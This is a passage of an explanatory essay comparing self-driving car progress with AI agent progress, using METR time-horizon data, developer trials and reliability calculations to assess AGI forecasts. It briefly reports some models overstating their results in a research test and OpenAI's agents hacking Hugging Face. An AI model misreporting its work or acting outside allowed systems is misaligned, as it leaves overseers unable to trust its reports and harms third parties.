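These failures are consistent with METR's finding that AI sped up Anthropic. A model that can't invent a new method can still write code, run experiments and find bugs for people who can, and Anthropic also uses stronger models than those it sells. But the failures count against extrapolations in which AI soon does all of the research, because the benchmarks measure judgment about what to try next less than they measure any other part of research.

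### Trials of developer productivity

METR also tested whether AI sped up programmers' ordinary work. In a trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterward they still believed AI had shortened the work by 20%.

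The leading models at the time had a 50% horizon of about an hour, which many people took as evidence that the models could already do much of a programmer's work. A benchmark task begins with a clear description and ends with an automatic test. The developers in the trial knew their projects thoroughly, had high standards for style and documentation, and spent time checking and correcting what the AI produced.

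METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported the results in February 2026. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for developers from the original trial, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For newly recruited developers, it shortened tasks by an estimated 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

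That problem is likely to get worse as the tools improve, since fewer programmers will agree to work without them. Researchers then have to rely more on self-reports, such as the 12-fold speed-up at Anthropic. Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points, an error that would make a forecast too early.

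## Arguments over whether the driving record applies to general AI

AI has improved faster at measured tasks than self-driving cars improved at driving. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the distance Tesla's software drives between takeovers was doubling about every 20 months, while time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. People who know both fields disagree about whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will take as long as self-driving cars did to become dependable without supervision.

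### Why agents may follow the same path

Karpathy drew on his five years at Tesla when he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that some jobs have a large "demo-to-product gap", meaning that a product is much harder to build than a demonstration, especially where failures are serious. He included the software that companies depend on, because one mistake can leak millions of people's personal records. He thought it would take about a decade before a company could use an agent like an employee or an intern, an estimate he based on experience and intuition ("it just feels like a decade to me").

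He changed part of this view within months. In February 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Fortune (2026) reports that he had delegated at least 80% of his coding to agents since December. But he was still telling the agents what to build, so this work was comparable to supervised driving. It shows that he underestimated how quickly agents would become useful, but it is weaker evidence of when an agent could replace an employee.

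In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) describes a mistake he thinks forecasters of both technologies make. If engineers take two years to make a system 90% reliable, a careless forecaster expects the last 10% to take about ten weeks. Gorman expects another two years just to reach 99%, by the same reasoning as Karpathy's march of nines.

In January 2025 Lee wrote that the mood in AI "feels a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018", the year of Waymo's minivan deal. That October, in his newsletter Understanding AI, he called AI's abilities impressive but expected businesses to need years, and the whole economy perhaps decades, to make full use of them. He gave the example of electric motors, which companies sold from the 1880s. Factories did not use them widely until the 1920s because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam-driven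 shaft.

Lee's argument about adoption has held up better than his comparison with 2018. Waymo's miles per disengagement rose by a fifth between 2018 and 2019, whereas METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about 40 hours in the 20 months after March 2025.

In May 2019 Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with all of a person's abilities, can't arrive before cars that drive anywhere, because AGI would be able to drive. Urmson expected those cars to take 30 to 50 years. The argument puts AGI decades away if AGI must do everything a person can and if Urmson's estimate is right. It doesn't rule out an earlier AI that transforms research or accounting without being able to drive, and many forecasts of general AI are about that kind of system.

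In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which a better system produces better training data. This took hours for AlphaZero, while self-driving took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving each new version could do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many uses of AI to develop at the slower pace, one industry or even one organization at a time, since much of what workers know isn't written down.

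Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a reply to that essay, also attributes much of the delay in self-driving to the need for field trials. The disagreement is therefore partly about which jobs an AI can practice without field trials. METR (2026) points out that developers can turn any task a computer can grade into a training exercise. AI may learn such tasks much as AlphaZero learned chess, but it may learn more slowly, as self-driving cars did, when only a client or a patient can judge the work.

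### Why agents may get there sooner

Christiano, who lost his bets on robotaxis, thinks people apply the lesson about reliability too widely. Driving depends unusually on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and a driver must not fail in the rare hard ones. Programmers can test and rethink their work before releasing it. He also doubts that driving is an easy problem that we should expect AI to solve first. Humans evolved to perceive and react quickly, so driving could be as hard for a machine as science.

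In 2023 he gave transformative AI, which he defined as having the economic effect of cheap simulations of any human expert, roughly a 30% chance by July 2033. In hindsight, he thought he should have given robotaxis about the same odds. But he had spent thousands of hours studying AI, and the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low, while the people he knew who worked on cars had thought it was too high.

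That difference in expert opinion is a good reason not to assume that general AI will be delayed as self-driving cars were, though expert opinion about AI is unstable. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?* describes skepticism about early AGI dates during 2025, until early 2026, when many experts suddenly began predicting that AI would soon improve itself explosively.

Patel told Karpathy that a robotaxi company has to build another car to serve more passengers, while an AI company can cheaply run another copy of its model. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. Patel also suggested that language models already have the common sense that self-driving engineers spent years trying to build, so moving an agent into a new job might be like moving a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy was less sure, because the models still made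 many mistakes.

Tesla is a useful test of the argument about copying. It can send new software to millions of customers' cars, but the drivers must still supervise. Easy copying helps a system spread quickly once it is reliable enough, but doesn't make it reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between availability and use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

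Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that AI will speed up AI research itself, which has no close parallel in driving, since a better robotaxi doesn't design the next one. Karpathy replied that programmers have used computers to speed up programming for decades, and that AI continues this gradual trend. Lee counted more than 30 places where Meta used its Llama models to create or filter training data for Llama 3, but he expects companies to keep people overseeing such work for many years. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This supports Kokotajlo's view on the pace of research but doesn't establish how capable an agent must become before it can work alone.

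### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of finishing correctly. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. METR credits the philosopher Toby Ord with observing that if tasks work this way, the success rate should fall exponentially with task length.

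An agent that checks its work can do much better. Suppose each attempt at a step fails with probability e, a check catches a share c of the failures, and the agent repeats the step whenever the check finds one. Each attempt has a chance e(1 − c) of slipping through wrong and a chance ec of leading to another attempt. The chance that the step ends wrong is therefore

e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

For an agent that is 99% reliable per attempt, e is 0.01.

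| Share of mistakes the check catches | Chance that a step ends wrong | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 60% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A check that catches nine mistakes in ten helps about as much as making the agent ten times more reliable. This is the best argument against applying the driving record to software, where tests are easy to run and a programmer can undo a bad change.

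One of the calculation's two generous assumptions is that the agent can undo every step. If 10 of the 100 steps take effect immediately, such as sending a payment, and the check catches 90% of mistakes on the others, the success rate falls from 90% to about 83%.

The other assumption is that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, whatever went wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives evidence against it. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying removes careless errors but doesn't supply a skill the model lacks, so even with a perfect test and unlimited retries, its success rate would have risen only from about 50% to about 67%.

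Cars can also correct their own mistakes, for example by steering back after drifting. But a car about to hit something has no time to check and retry, and a company can't rehearse the maneuver with the same pedestrian beforehand.

### Failure, checking, fallback and breadth

The harm from failure differs more between tasks than between cars and computers. Karpathy's example of leaked records is reasonable, and the speed of agents adds to the risk. If an agent made a disastrous mistake only once in seven years of human work, a thousand agents working ten times as fast as people would make one about every six hours. Agents have also done damage outside their developers' systems. Wiblin (2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Yet people already accept frequent errors in first drafts, throwaway programs and searches, and no regulator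 has to approve those uses one by one.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, notes that Waymo had to make its cars reliable before the public could ride in them, while AI companies release agents whose abilities are far ahead of their reliability. Early release gives developers evidence from real use much sooner than Waymo got it, but it also makes widespread use of agents weak evidence that they can work alone.

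Whether people can check the work matters as much as the harm a mistake can do. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They conclude that people still spend their time deciding what to build, verifying the result and taking responsibility for it.

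A simple calculation supports them. If writing code took 26% of the work behind a release, and agents made that part eight times as fast, releases would rise by 30%. If coding were instantaneous, they would rise by only about 35%. Lines of code are a crude measure of speed, so the 26% is only illustrative, though it falls within the 9% to 61% that earlier studies found. The calculation holds only while people do the other 74%. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep doing most of it, partly by choosing to pass laws that make humans accountable. Kokotajlo expects AI to become able to do all of it. The driving record gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since California's rules kept safety drivers in Tesla's Bay Area cars after Tesla had removed them in Texas.

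Human fallback is easier to arrange for software agents than for cars, because an agent can stop and wait for help without blocking traffic. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by the programmer Boris Tane to have agents respond first when a company's systems break, with a person called only for new kinds of failure. Waymo's remote assistance works similarly. *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, an essay skeptical of Waymo, concedes that its cars recognize when they need help, so staff don't have to watch each one.

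Tane's plan depends on agents having the same ability, and it is a bad sign that some models overstated their results in Epoch AI's research test. Hochstein expects strange failures when companies rely on agents to keep other software running, because agents are themselves extremely complex software. METR also warns that an agent needing half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes a person longer.

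The range of work that general AI must handle counts against its quick arrival. Driving is one job, and Waymo has needed six years since opening in the Phoenix suburbs to reach 13 to 15 areas. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These measurements date from 2025 and early 2026, so the levels are out of date. But computer use was improving about as fast as software and was roughly two years behind, a much shorter lag than the one between Phoenix and the rest of the country.

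### The three links in a time-horizon forecast

A forecaster might extend METR's curve and predict that by a certain date AI will do a month of work unsupervised. Like Musk's mileage forecast, this prediction depends on a growth link, a capability link and a threshold link.

The prediction that AI's time horizon would keep growing has held up well. METR's 2025 trend implied that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in about 2030. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, AI would reach it in mid-2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if it doubles every seven months.

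The link from measured capability to real work is weaker. METR says its tasks are clearly specified and resemble work that a new hire with little background could do. Scores are also substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. Wiblin lists the gap between such clean tasks and messy real work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* asks why AI had not automated jobs made of tasks much shorter than its measured time horizon. Two of the reasons it gives are differences between domains and poor reliability.

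The threshold link hasn't been established. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The 50% horizon needed for 98% success on tasks that take a person 40 hours depends on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The table compares Ord's exponential with METR's usual curve, on which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

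| How success falls with task length | 50% horizon needed | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | about 1,400 hours | spring 2028 | late 2029 |
| METR's curve | about 3,600 hours | autumn 2028 | late summer 2030 |

Both curves start from a horizon of 40 hours today, but the threshold is about 2.6 times as high on METR's curve as on the exponential. That difference moves the date by only about five months, or about ten months at the slower rate. So a forecaster who trusted the growth and capability links could give a useful range of dates without knowing the threshold exactly, but if the capability link fails, none of the four dates is of much use.

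Better data could narrow the range of estimates for the threshold, but it would be expensive to collect. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. The 3/F rule gives the same number, since a system must succeed 300 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time.

### Rules for forecasters

Forecasters can draw some practical rules from the driving record, but each of them would have misled someone who followed it mechanically.

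The first rule is to measure performance without supervision. Tesla's figure of one major collision per 5.3 million miles describes the software and the driver together. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a driverless mile is a finished piece of work that a client accepts without anyone correcting it along the way, which is roughly what the Remote Labor Index counts. In logs of supervised use that programmers volunteered, cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in the version the programmer saved.

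Counting only driverless results would have hidden Waymo's progress in early 2020, months before its public service opened, because nearly all of its 20 million miles had a human at the wheel. Supervised results are more useful for predicting a first launch, and unsupervised ones for predicting whether the service can grow.

Forecasters should also choose a fixed domain before fitting a curve, so that a shift to easier roads or tasks isn't mistaken for progress. Following several domains separately is safer than following one, which may turn out to be the wrong one. Most experts expected driverless cars to appear first on highways, and a forecaster who followed only highways would have missed the robotaxis that appeared on slow city streets. For AI, the domains should include some where it does badly, such as visual computer use.

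Stating a threshold in advance makes a forecast testable, but the threshold can still be the wrong one, as Musk's 10 billion miles showed. A forecaster who had required Waymo to match its 2020 rate of about 30,000 miles per disengagement would have wrongly expected no driverless service in San Francisco in 2022, when the latest rate was about 7,900.

A threshold works better when it applies to an outcome, such as causing fewer injuries per mile than human drivers, than when it applies to a predictor such as fleet miles. Cruise would still have passed an outcome threshold, since it was reporting 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in the year it lost its permits. The threshold therefore also needs to cover rare and severe failures, which the record is often too short to show.

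The last rule is to test a curve on years it was not fitted to, over a period at least as long as the forecast. The Gompertz curves for Waymo and Cruise were fairly accurate for one year, so a forecaster who had held out only that year would have trusted them. The next year, the Waymo curve was wrong by a factor of seven.

A trend that holds up over a longer test period can still fail when developers change their methods. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that, on METR's longer tasks alone, time horizons grew from 2023 to 2025 at a rate within 11% of the rate since 2019. The seven-month doubling time looked stable, but 20 months later it had underestimated the horizon about sixfold. Testing the Waymo forecast on held-out years would have exposed its overconfidence if there had been enough of them, but no amount of past data would have shown how much reasoning models were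 about to add to AI time horizons.
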